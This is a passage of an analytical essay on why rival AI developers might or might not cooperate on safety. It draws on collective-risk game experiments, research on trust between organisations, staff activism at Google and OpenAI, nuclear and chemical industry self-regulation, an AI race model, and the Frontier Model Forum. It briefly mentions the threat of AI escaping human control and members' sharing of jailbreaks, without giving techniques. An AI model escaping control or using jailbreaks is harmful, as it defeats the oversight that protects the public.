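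Better science could narrow the range while there is still time to act. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this by telling some groups at first only that the target lay between $0 and $240. Three of these ten groups raised enough to meet a target of $120, the middle of that range. Other groups learned halfway through that the target lay between $108 and $132, and seven of those ten raised at least $120. With so few groups, chance could explain the difference. Only two of the ten groups given the narrower range raised the $132 needed to guarantee safety, although it would have cost each member just $22 of their $40.

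Advanced AI looks like the game with the wide range. Players contribute restraint instead of chips, and nobody knows how much is enough, because nobody knows how capable a system would have to be to escape human control. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, describes a meeting that the safety nonprofit FAR.AI held in October 2026. His working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to begin recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better one. The members got on well and nearly all were worried, but their conditions ranged from repairing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the conditions differed so widely because the members were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a stronger version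 of today's AI, others machines that run their own factories, and others an intelligence whose reasons no human could follow.

The students in Magdeburg at least knew that the limit lay between 100 and 200. Governments or companies could replace the unknown natural limit with an agreed one, such as a ceiling on computing power. But people would have to enforce that ceiling. Fear of the disaster would not be enough, since a company that went slightly over the ceiling would probably not cause one.

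### Disagreement about the odds

Milinski's players all knew the chance of disaster. Suppose instead that they had to judge it for themselves, and that three of the six put it at 90% and three at 10%. The doubters would give nothing, because they would expect to keep €36 that way. The worried three would then have to pay the full €120, which is all the money they have, so they would rather keep it and risk losing it. The group would fail just as it would if all six thought the risk was low. With only two doubters, the other four could still raise the €120 by paying €30 each, because the €10 they would have left is more than the €4 they would otherwise expect to keep.

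That sort of rescue is hard to imagine with AI if the least careful developer determines the risk for everyone. If four companies put the risk at 90% and a fifth puts it at 10%, their average estimate is 74%, but the outcome depends on the fifth company's estimate. In Conitzer's two-player model, the type of game depends on the size of the risk, so companies with different estimates may disagree about whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

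Agreeing on the facts would not remove every disagreement. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) models players who can give up some of their payoff to learn the risk, and who contribute only if it exceeds the level they will tolerate. Two governments could accept the same risk estimate of 5% and still choose differently, because one of them considers that risk acceptable in exchange for military superiority.

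Learning the facts also costs money, and each party would rather someone else paid. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026), which includes the spread of AI among such dilemmas, studies a game in which players can pay to find out how many contributors their group needs. Cheap information made groups more successful, but expensive information made them less so. When buyers shared what they learned with their group, cooperation took hold at lower levels of risk. Random errors in passing the information on did no harm, but deliberate falsehoods did, especially when they came from the best-connected members of a network. A large enough campaign of falsehoods brought cooperation close to collapse, though it recovered once their source was gone.

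These results come from simulated players following simple rules, but they suggest a role for scientists who trust one another across company or national lines. Even if these scientists could not restrain their employers, they could pool evidence about dangerous capabilities and bring estimates of the risk closer together. People outside their circle would have to believe them, and a company that profits from a low estimate has a reason to prevent that.

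### Perceived risk and small groups

In the model in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2021), by LaCroix and Mohseni, the outcome also depends on what people believe about the risk. LaCroix and Mohseni wanted to know why voluntary ethics codes for AI research have so little effect. An earlier survey had found 84 such codes. They simulated 100 researchers in groups of up to 20. Each researcher either gives up a share *c* of what they have to follow a safety norm, or ignores the norm. If too few members of a group follow it, there is a probability *r* that everyone in that group loses a share *m* of what they have. Researchers then compare themselves with others at random and tend to copy whoever is doing better.

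Both *r* and *m* are perceived values, and only their product matters. A 1% chance of losing everything motivates these researchers no more than the certainty of losing 1%. This makes it hard to get cooperation on unlikely catastrophes, because even people who accept that the worst could happen will refuse a modest sacrifice if they think it improbable enough.

Following the norm is worthwhile only when the expected loss (*r* × *m*), multiplied by the chance that one's own choice tips the group into success, is greater than the cost (*c*). Small groups do better because each member's choice is more likely to tip the result. Suppose half of all researchers follow the norm and a group succeeds if at least half of its members do. One member's choice then tips a group of two 50% of the time, a group of ten 25% of the time and a group of twenty 18% of the time. If the expected loss is half of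 what a researcher has, the norm is worth following in a group of two when it costs less than 25% of what they have, and in a group of twenty when it costs less than about 9%.

LaCroix and Mohseni therefore advise organisers to keep the burden of cooperation low, start with small voluntary groups, avoid bundling many demands and assess the risk accurately. They add that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it. That is risky advice for anyone who depends on being believed, because people who find that a warning was exaggerated will perceive less risk the next time.

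A more serious limit of their case for small groups is that, in the model, a group that cooperates escapes whatever happens to the others, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm careful laboratories. Small groups may still be a good place for safe habits to begin. The model also assumes that people keep their promises to cooperate, but most of the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment broke theirs when the target was very uncertain.

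*Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua et al., 2026) models a population in which the risk of collective loss and the cost of cooperating both rise as people defect and fall as they cooperate. Universal defection, with the risk and cost at their highest, is always stable. Better outcomes can be stable too, and the starting point determines which one the population reaches. In one setting, groups of eight need five contributors. If we hold the risk at its maximum and the cost at 15% of each player's money, the paper's formula implies that cooperation spreads only once about 36% of the population already cooperates. Cutting the cost to 5% lowers that figure to about 24%. A temporary subsidy could therefore have a lasting effect if it came early enough.

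Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, study protection that does nothing until enough members join, such as a network for spotting epidemics across borders. A lone first member contributes but gets no protection. Making the system more effective cannot help that member get started, although it can help keep an established system going. A handful of people who trust one another could overcome this by joining together.

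### Harm that allows no second try

People often learn to cooperate by failing first. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on Milinski's experiment, told IPS that the groups that failed could get better at reaching the target if they played again. Gradual harms give people a chance to try again. When a fishing fleet takes too many fish, everyone sees the catch shrink, and usually enough fish remain to make another agreement worthwhile.

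*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, gives three reasons why this kind of learning may fail for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Overfishing becomes less rewarding as it continues, whereas a lead in AI may grow with use. Fishing fleets compete every year, but a race to build AI could happen only once. Rivals can also see that fish stocks have collapsed more easily than they can see a flaw in someone else's software.

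Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, because states reached some agreements about them without two nuclear powers first fighting a nuclear war. The post replies that those states had advantages that AI developers lack: each side could retaliate after an attack, tests left traces that others could detect, and diplomats had decades to work. This argument is an analogy without data, and it relies on the most abrupt accounts of how AI might develop. If progress is more gradual, companies and states could learn partly from smaller failures. Conitzer notes that recent hacking incidents have made the risk to computer security undeniable, and that the past two years brought safety failures he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated.

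A company that has fixed the faults behind several small accidents may also wrongly conclude that it can fix whatever comes next. Another problem, which Barrett and Dannenberg raise about climate change, is that the clearest warnings may come when little time remains to act on them.

### What the games leave out

Players in Milinski's experiment could not win each other's money. Companies and states face a common danger but also compete for profit and power, and models of AI races add a prize for the winner. The effect of a prize depends heavily on the risk. Suppose that a player who gave nothing, and so caused the group to miss its target, would receive a bonus if disaster did not strike. At a 90% chance of disaster, the bonus would have to exceed €160 for giving nothing to pay better, on average, than giving a fair share in a group that met its target. At 60%, it would have to exceed only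 €10.

The players also began with equal sums and equal influence. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others in which the software made three players in each group pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. When the players could then choose for themselves, the richer three still gave much less than the others. Groups did far better when members could announce what they intended to give, because the rich could offer to make up the difference and the poor were willing to believe them. A leading AI company that wants its rivals to hold back may have to make a similar offer. The consent of very large players may also be essential. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that China and the United States emit so much that other countries cannot avert dangerous warming without them.

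Finally, the experimenters counted every contribution and told the players the results. In the ten-round games, this let players see whether the group was on track and adjust what they gave. Nobody monitors AI companies this way. A company can announce a pause in training and secretly continue, or it can actually pause and find that its rivals don't believe it. Rival companies that can't observe one another's restraint have to decide much as Barrett and Dannenberg's students did, based only on pledges.

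## How do personal ties change what an organisation does?

People more readily believe a pledge from someone they have dealt with for years. A researcher at one AI company may be sure that a friend at a rival would never lie to her about a paused training run, but the friend does not decide whether the run restarts. Their trust changes what the companies do only if it influences decisions that neither of them makes alone.

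### From two people to two organisations

Scholars disagree about whether organisations can trust each other, or whether only the people who deal with each other on their behalf, called boundary spanners, can. *How Organizational Is Interorganizational Trust?* (Schilke and Lumineau, 2023) describes two camps. One holds that only individuals can trust, so trust between firms is just the ties among their employees. The other points to newcomers, who learn from colleagues which partners to rely on and so continue a trust they did not create. Schilke and Lumineau argue that in most organisations, the decision to trust depends partly on shared rules and habits and partly on the individual.

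The balance can shift over time. Schilke and Karen Cook proposed in 2013 that trust starts with the boundary spanners. As more of their colleagues deal with the partner, they form a common view of how reliable it is, and regular ways of working develop from it. Suppose two safety researchers at rival AI companies warn each other whenever a model behaves dangerously. At first, only those two know that the warnings are worth acting on. Then each brings in colleagues, who find the warnings accurate. After a year or two, the companies have a weekly call and a contract that says what each may do with the other's information. Someone who joins the call later may never meet the two researchers, but still acts on a warning the same day.

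An outsider can also trust an employee without trusting the organisation. Kroeger (2012) argues in *Trusting organizations* that trust in a person extends to the organisation only if the outsider sees that person's conduct as typical of it. If a researcher tells her friend that she cares about safety but her managers don't, she makes herself more believable and her company less so. She may benefit if the friend trusts only her, because a valuable outside contact gives an employee more power at work.

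One employee's trust in a partner organisation may not spread to colleagues. Lumineau and Schilke (2018), in *Trust development across levels of analysis*, argue that colleagues adopt a new belief about a partner only if they notice and value the opinion of the person who holds it. That depends on the person's status, connections and persuasiveness, so a junior researcher's confidence in a rival company may never reach the people who negotiate with it. Once a belief spreads, it becomes part of the organisation's routines, and no single employee can easily change it. Distrust can become routine in the same way. People who have a bad first experience with a partner press for formal controls, and later employees may take the controls as a sign that the partner is untrustworthy.

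Trust between organisations can grow without starting from a friendship between two people. In *From interpersonal to interorganisational trust*, Vanneste (2016) simulated a form of indirect reciprocity in which A helps B and C then helps A. If B and C work for the same company, A has reason to trust the company as well as its individual employees. In the simulation, this built trust between organisations even when many people took part, helping meant giving something up, and some people returned favours less than others. Indirect reciprocity could work better than direct reciprocity.

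A simple calculation suggests that people at different companies have more reason to help each other when colleagues also return favours. Suppose that each time an engineer deals with another company, there is an 80% chance that she will deal with it again, and that she is equally likely to deal with any of 50 people there. Her chance of ever meeting the same person again is only about 7%. If a favour is worth three times as much to the recipient as the helper gives up, Nowak's condition for reciprocity requires a chance above one third. She therefore gains by helping if any of the 50 will return the favour, but not if only the person she helped will. Vanneste found that a boundary spanner, someone who handles dealings with another organisation, can strengthen this exchange for everyone, for example by starting it. A boundary spanner can also weaken it by building their own trust at the expense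 of other people's.

People who represent their organisation to outsiders have to satisfy both the outsiders and their own colleagues. Kroeger notes that outsiders trust a representative who shows some independence from their employer, while colleagues who doubt the representative's loyalty may want proof of hard bargaining. A concession that wins outsiders' trust can therefore alarm colleagues.

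### Trust in a contact and trust in a company

In *Does Trust Matter?* (1998), Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone used questionnaires to measure two kinds of trust in 107 relationships between buyers and suppliers of electrical equipment. Interpersonal trust is a person's trust in their contact at the other company. Interorganisational trust is the extent to which members of one organisation share a trusting view of the other. In surveys of this type, people rate on a seven-point scale how far they agree that their contact has always been even-handed with them, or would look out for their interests even to the contact's own disadvantage. They then rate similar statements about the company, such as that it keeps its promises or would take a chance to profit at their expense.

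Trust between the contacts and trust between the firms were highly correlated but distinct, and they had different effects on negotiation and performance. *Interorganizational Trust*, a review by Zaheer and Harris (2006), reports that trust between the firms was associated with better performance, which the researchers measured with four questions about how well the relationship met its goals. The researchers found no support for the claim that trust between the contacts reduces conflict between the firms. Gulati and Sytch (2008) cite the same study among work linking trust between organisations to easier negotiation and less conflict. One plausible reading is that a good relationship between two contacts helps mainly by leading their firms to trust each other, and achieves little otherwise.

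Trust can save firms a lot of negotiating time. In *The Economic Value of Trust in Supplier-Buyer Relations*, Dyer and Chu examined 453 relationships between carmakers and suppliers in the United States, Japan and Korea. The carmaker that suppliers trusted least spent twice as large a share of its meeting time with them on drawing up contracts and haggling as the most trusted one. Zaheer and Harris note that Dyer and Chu acknowledge the causation may run the other way, with firms trusting each other because their dealings go well.

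How firms came to trust each other also differed by country. An earlier study by Dyer and Chu found that in Japan, trust between two firms grew with the time since their first dealings. This was not the case in the United States or Korea, where trust was associated with repeated exchange. Early friendly contact may therefore matter more in some countries than in others, which is relevant to anyone trying to build ties between companies across borders.

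Zaheer and Harris also review a 2002 study of alliances, in which trust among senior executives helped companies form an alliance and settle disputes, while trust among middle managers made its daily work more efficient. A network of AI safety researchers might therefore improve the exchange of technical information without bringing about a joint pause, which executives would have to agree to. Their review cites a 2003 study by Jap and Anderson, which found that trust between the people who handled relations between organisations improved performance, but less so as the organisations became more opportunistic. This suggests that personal trust would help least when an AI company has the most to gain by cheating.

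Most of this research concerns firms that trade with each other, where both sides usually lose if the relationship breaks down. Rival AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, so each may gain from the other's trouble. Personal trust could therefore probably achieve less between them than it does between trading partners.

### When the boundary spanner leaves

Kroeger interviewed people in British book publishing, where an editor's success often depends on close relationships with one or more bestselling authors. When a competitor hires the editor away, the authors commonly follow, since the publisher was connected to them only through the editor.

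People change jobs often enough to threaten links that depend on them. Suppose two researchers maintain a link between AI companies, and each has a 15% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that both are still in place after three years is 38%. If the link depends on one person in each of four companies, the chance that all four are still in place is 14%.

Losing a boundary spanner does most harm when the relationship is already under strain. In a 1992 study that Zaheer and Harris describe, relationships were more likely to end when the two sides no longer met each other's needs, but less likely to end if their boundary spanners were attached to each other. That attachment gave the relationship some protection against a change in the partners' interests. The relationship loses that protection when either person leaves.

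Employers who notice how much depends on one employee may try to control that person more tightly, for instance by having a lawyer sit in on every call. Kroeger warns that this can backfire. Representatives earn trust partly by doing more than their job requires, and nobody can order them to do that. If they can no longer make decisions, they may also be unable to reassure the partner organisation. A company does better to let several employees build their own relationships with the partner, although this spreads confidential information more widely.

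### Speaking up and walking out

Staff can also change their own company's conduct without any tie to a rival. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between voice, or complaining in order to change an organisation, and exit, or leaving it. Two cases in the AI industry show that combining the two can have a strong effect, though not always in favour of caution.

In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. The number of signatories later reached about 4,000, less than 5% of the workforce, and about a dozen people resigned. In June, Google said that it would not renew the contract, and Pichai published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. The employees won partly because Google had little revenue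 to lose. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, and the company's yearly revenue was above $100 billion. The employees had less effect on the Pentagon, which continued the programme with other contractors.

At OpenAI, staff used the same kind of pressure to overturn a decision by the nonprofit board that oversaw the company. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. One of the three, Ilya Sutskever, had signed the letter.

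The employees were cooperating in an assurance game. Anyone who resigned alone would have lost their job and changed nothing, but the nine in ten who threatened to resign could have left the company with few staff. Each new signature made it safer for the next person to sign, and Microsoft's offer of jobs meant that employees would lose less if they carried out the threat.

The staff had reasons to oppose the board besides any preference for speed over safety. The board had given few details to explain its decision, and many employees thought it was about to destroy the company. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The episode shows that solidarity among staff can defeat the people whose job is to restrain a company. Solidarity can also restrain the company when those people fail to. Which of these happens depends on what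 the staff want and believe, and staff who own shares in a fast-growing firm may differ from the public on both.

Leverage of this kind also depends on how hard the staff are to replace. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is surpassing human abilities in one domain after another. If it comes to surpass them in most AI research, employers will worry less about researchers threatening to quit. Staff who want to use their influence, as the signatories of the 2026 petition for a slowdown did, may have more of it now than later.

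### Competing for recruits

Because researchers are scarce, they can put pressure on companies before joining one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that many of the thousands of candidates his company has recruited joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them. He calls this a race to the top, meaning that one company sets an example and competition spreads it.

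The mechanism is plausible because it doesn't require rivals to be generous. A company that loses good candidates over a safety practice can win them back by copying it, but this only makes financial sense if the candidates are worth more to the company than the practice costs. Suppose a practice costs $50 million a year, and the company values each top researcher at $5 million a year more than the next-best applicant. The practice pays for itself if it attracts ten of them. But if holding back a model would cost $2 billion in sales, the company would need to attract 400. Recruitment should therefore be better at spreading fairly cheap practices than at slowing companies down.

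Candidates must also be able to see a company's practices to influence them. They can read a published safety policy, but will find it hard to learn how often managers overrule it. A company might respond to their complaints by publishing a better policy and changing little else. Amodei's report that rivals became more interested would be consistent with this.

Amodei is in a good position to know what recruits say, but he has an obvious interest in concluding that Anthropic improves its rivals. He does not name the practice in the story, so nobody can check when each company adopted it. He is more candid about another problem, which is that the leading company has the most influence over the others but also accelerates the whole field by being ahead. If a company builds more powerful models to attract people who care about safety, the acceleration may cancel out the benefit of the extra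 care. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record over six years supports the strategy, though he concedes that the company has made many mistakes.

Hirschman's distinction between leaving an organisation and objecting from within it suggests a further problem. Cautious researchers who move to another company can no longer object inside the one they left. If most of them gather at the company they consider safest, the least careful developer may have nobody left who would object.

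### Owned and lent power

Researchers who persuade their chief executive have still not persuaded everyone with power over the company. The writer Samo Burja distinguishes between owned power, which others cannot easily take away, and borrowed power, which a person keeps only while those who granted it approve of its use. Mark Zuckerberg owns much of his power over Meta, because his special shares carry most of the votes. Altman had no such shares when the board dismissed him. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind for its parent company, Alphabet. Elon Musk holds a larger stake in his AI business than most chief executives do, but the business needs a lot of outside money to keep growing.

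The OpenAI crisis shows that a chief executive's power does not always come from the body that formally grants it. The board could formally take back the power it had given Altman, but the staff and Microsoft could give him another company to run, and the board's own authority lasted only as long as employees were willing to work under it. A director who plans to restrain a chief executive needs to know beforehand who would support the move.

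The law also limits what a company's leaders can do. Directors of an ordinary American company owe duties to it and its shareholders, and cannot simply spend its money on the good of the world. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that has directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. This gives its leaders more freedom to put that purpose ahead of profit, and Amodei says they have at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of their lead. But investors can still refuse to put up more money, and a company that cannot pay for computing power soon falls behind and loses its influence as an example to others.

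A cautious chief executive may also expect that the board would appoint a successor who speeds up again, so that their caution would slow the company only temporarily. They may therefore decide to stay and race, believing a replacement would be worse. Several leaders can each believe this sincerely, and perhaps correctly, and together keep the race going.

What a chief executive's backers will accept depends partly on what rivals do. If one company slows alone, investors can punish it by moving their money to a faster one. If all the leading companies slow together, there may be no faster one to move to, except perhaps a new entrant. A chief executive who would lose the job by pausing alone might therefore keep it in a joint pause. This is the best reason to think that friendship among chief executives could matter despite the limits on each of them. Each would still have to persuade their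 own backers at about the same time. Heads of state face a version of the same problem, since others can withdraw their power too.

### What outlasts the people

Some cooperation survives the people who began it. One publisher in Kroeger's study had worked closely with the same printer since soon after the Second World War. The production director said trust between the two firms had grown over sixty to seventy years, and three other people confirmed it, including a former sales director of the printer. Nobody who was there at the start still worked for either company.

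New employees had learned how to treat the partner, either from the person they replaced or from colleagues who had picked up the habit. This is a reason for an AI company to have a departing safety contact introduce their successor to the people at the other company, instead of leaving behind a list of names. The successor must then rebuild some of the trust. Kroeger argues that following the old routine is not enough, because a partner wants to see that the new person is committed too. Several people in the study said that a firm's habits of trust also depended on hiring people suited to maintaining them.

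Written terms can help. In a 2002 study that Zaheer and Harris cite, more complex contracts went with more trust, and both went with better performance, despite critics' worry that contracts signal distrust. Gulati and Nickerson's study of 222 arrangements for buying car components, *Interorganizational Trust, Governance Choice, and Exchange Performance*, broadly supported the idea that existing trust can partly replace formal governance and can also make it work better. Another study in Zaheer and Harris's review found that fair treatment by a person builds trust in that person, while fair procedures build trust in the organisation. A researcher who always shares warnings promptly earns a good reputation, but if the company has a rule about when to share them and keeps to it, the researcher's successor can also benefit from the trust the company has earned.

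Whether staff keep a former colleague's commitments also depends on the organisation they work for. Schilke and Lumineau propose that an organisation is more likely to trust collectively if its members share a strong sense of what it stands for. Its formal rules also matter, as does the extent to which only a few people deal with outsiders. But an organisation can also distrust collectively. For example, a company with a strong identity built around beating its rivals could teach every recruit to suspect them.

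Routines are more likely to last when people gain from them. Kroeger points out that established trust benefits some groups within an organisation, who then have a reason to defend it. The printer needed the publisher's orders and the publisher needed its books printed, so someone at each firm would have noticed at once if the relationship had failed. Fewer people have a reason to defend a promise of restraint, because the company gives something up every year and the benefit is that a disaster doesn't happen. Google published its 2018 promise under its chief executive's name. In February 2025 the company removed the passage that ruled out weapons, and no outside party had the right to stop it.

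## When do rival companies hold one another to safety rules?

Rival companies can give one another the power to enforce safety promises. American nuclear operators did so after an accident in 1979. But after a far deadlier accident in 1984, American chemical makers set up a programme that at first relied on each company to keep its promises.

### Reactors and chemical plants

In 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the problem, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The crew there stopped the leak in time, but nobody told the crew in Pennsylvania what to look for. Later that year, the country's nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, to inspect one another's plants and share such lessons. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history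 of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because another bad accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country.

An INPO inspection team has about twenty members, some on loan from other utilities. They spend around two weeks at a nuclear plant watching people work, then grade it from 1 to 5. INPO shares the grade with the other utilities but not with the public. At a yearly meeting, the utilities' chief executives hear which plants did well and which did badly, so an executive whose plant got a poor grade has to sit among people whose own businesses that plant puts at risk.

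Utilities face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Their mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Under federal law, if an accident does more damage than the operator's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute.

At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked only after the government regulator had acted. INPO, the industry's own safety body, had criticised the plant for years without getting its managers to change much. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can fine or close plants, shut it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's directors and blamed senior management, and within months the company's president had resigned and its chairman had retired early.

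Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The drop cannot all be credited to INPO, because the Commission tightened its own rules in the same period and every utility joined INPO, leaving no outsiders for comparison. INPO and the Commission also missed damage at Davis-Besse for years. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

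A gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. Four years later the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. Members had to sign up and report their own progress. For more than a decade the association sent no outside inspectors and expelled no members for falling short.

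In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme using the toxic emissions that thousands of American chemical plants had to report by law between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each company by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. Companies that polluted more than was normal for their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

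This does not prove that membership slowed companies down, because they chose whether to join, and those that did may have had harder problems to fix. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Jason Finger later compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme. They again found that members' plants polluted more, by about 16%, but also that they had roughly two-thirds fewer accidents. An explosion wrecks a company's own plant and attracts news coverage, while neighbours can rarely trace a slow release of poison to its source. Codes without sanctions may therefore help companies do what is already in their interest, such as preventing explosions, but fail where the harm falls on other people.

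Askell and colleagues suggest that INPO did better because it had an agreement with a regulator that could monitor the programme and punish offenders. That probably explains much of the difference, but the utilities also had an easier task. Most of them were regional monopolies in 1979, so a plant that closed for repairs lost no customers to a careless rival, whereas chemical makers competed with one another. But competition need not ruin an arrangement that already works. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not generally get worse at reactors whose new owners sold their power in open markets.

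### A race between AI developers

Some people expect the first company to build very powerful AI to win almost everything, whereas no electricity company wins that much by starting its reactor first, even in an open market. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety competing teams would give up for such a prize.

The model has *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s*, using the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward rivals. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a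 disaster. When *μ* is small, differences in skill matter little, and a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. All choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. But it also becomes slightly more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, they take every precaution.

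The table applies the model's formulas with *μ* = 1, which means the gap between the best and worst possible teams equals what a team can gain by abandoning safety altogether.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if no team knows anyone's skill | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
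| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Every version of this race is safer with less enmity and more dangerous with more teams. Surprisingly, it is also more dangerous when all the teams know one another's skill, because the leader then has to worry about the runner-up. The runner-up can win only if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than the gap in skill between them. It will take that risk if its own riskier victory is worth more to it than the leader's safer one. To deter it, the leader cuts its own safety to the gap in skill divided by *e*, the level of enmity. The leader therefore takes more risk when its lead is narrow, as it usually is when there are many teams.

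The effect persists when skill matters much more than risk-taking. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 10% for two teams and 22% for five when everyone knows everything. When each team knows only its own skill, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1% for five, because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

AI companies are closest to the last column, since they publish test scores and can try one another's products. In the model, that kind of openness intensifies the race. Openness about precautions could have the opposite effect. Askell and colleagues argue that a company becomes easier to trust when it shows others what it is doing. A company that wants to reassure its rivals might therefore publish its safety tests and say little about how far ahead it is. But outsiders also need to know what a system can do to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

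Enmity (*e*) is the part of the model that trust can change. Armstrong and his co-authors propose building trust between groups, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. If these measures worked, companies would take fewer risks even without a signed agreement, because each would mind losing less. This supports the view that personal ties matter greatly, but *e* has to measure the enmity felt by whoever sets the company's safety level, who is seldom the researcher with a friend at a rival firm. Shared ownership might reduce enmity more. Google owns a stake in Anthropic, so it has some financial reason to mind less if Anthropic wins.

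The percentages are not forecasts, because the model's race has a single finish line and its teams cannot make agreements or learn from small accidents. Askell and colleagues think AI development may instead be a race without end, which would keep up the pressure to cut back on safety but give companies time to punish and reward one another.

### Five factors

Askell and colleagues name five factors that favour cooperation: high trust, shared upside (a higher payoff *a* if both sides cooperate), low exposure (a higher payoff *b* for cooperating alone), low advantage (a lower payoff *c* for defecting alone) and shared downside (a lower payoff *d* if both defect).

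When each side prefers to match the other's choice, cooperating is better if the probability that the other side will cooperate is above (*d* − *b*)/((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)). In the assurance game, where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 4, 0, 3 and 2, this gives the earlier threshold of two-thirds. Modest changes in incentives can greatly reduce the trust needed. Raising *a* or *b* by one point, or lowering *c* or *d* by one point, reduces the threshold to one half. Making all four changes reduces it to zero, so that any chance of the other side cooperating is enough.

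| Factor | Nuclear operators after 1979 | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Inspectors visit, and every chief executive hears the grades | Companies mostly rely on one another's published statements |
| Shared upside | The public goes on accepting nuclear power | The public goes on accepting AI |
| Low exposure | A cautious monopoly keeps its customers | A cautious company may lose customers, staff and investors |
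| Low advantage | Carelessness brings higher premiums, fines or closure | Carelessness may bring the lead |
| Shared downside | One accident could close every plant | One disaster could ruin every company, along with much else |

AI companies have the same reasons as nuclear companies to want everyone in their industry to be careful, but careful AI companies lack the protection that careful nuclear companies have. As Askell and colleagues point out, the downside also motivates only companies that believe in it, which gives cautious companies less reason to go first.

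AI companies also have no settled view of how much testing is enough, whereas everyone at INPO could agree on what a badly run nuclear control room looks like. An AI company may therefore test too little without meaning to, and its rivals may not be able to tell.

### What the AI companies have built

So far, AI companies have copied INPO's practice of passing on lessons. The industry founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in July 2023. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is not among them.

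*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement that all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and threats, such as attempts to gain access to a model or tamper with it. It also covers capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Sharing is voluntary, and the information stays among the members.

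The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum had used them to write guidance on requests that could serve innocent or dangerous purposes. The Forum also planned to try sharing with frontier companies that are not members. The update does not state how many warnings were shared or give an example of a company that held back a model because of one.

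Sharing warnings about jailbreaks is fairly easy to sustain. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so a company that warns its rivals gives away little, can expect warnings in return, and doesn't have to slow down. Sharing news about dangerous capabilities is more delicate, because a company that warns rivals its model can now do something alarming also reveals how much progress it has made. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this sort of knowledge makes the companies in the lead less careful.

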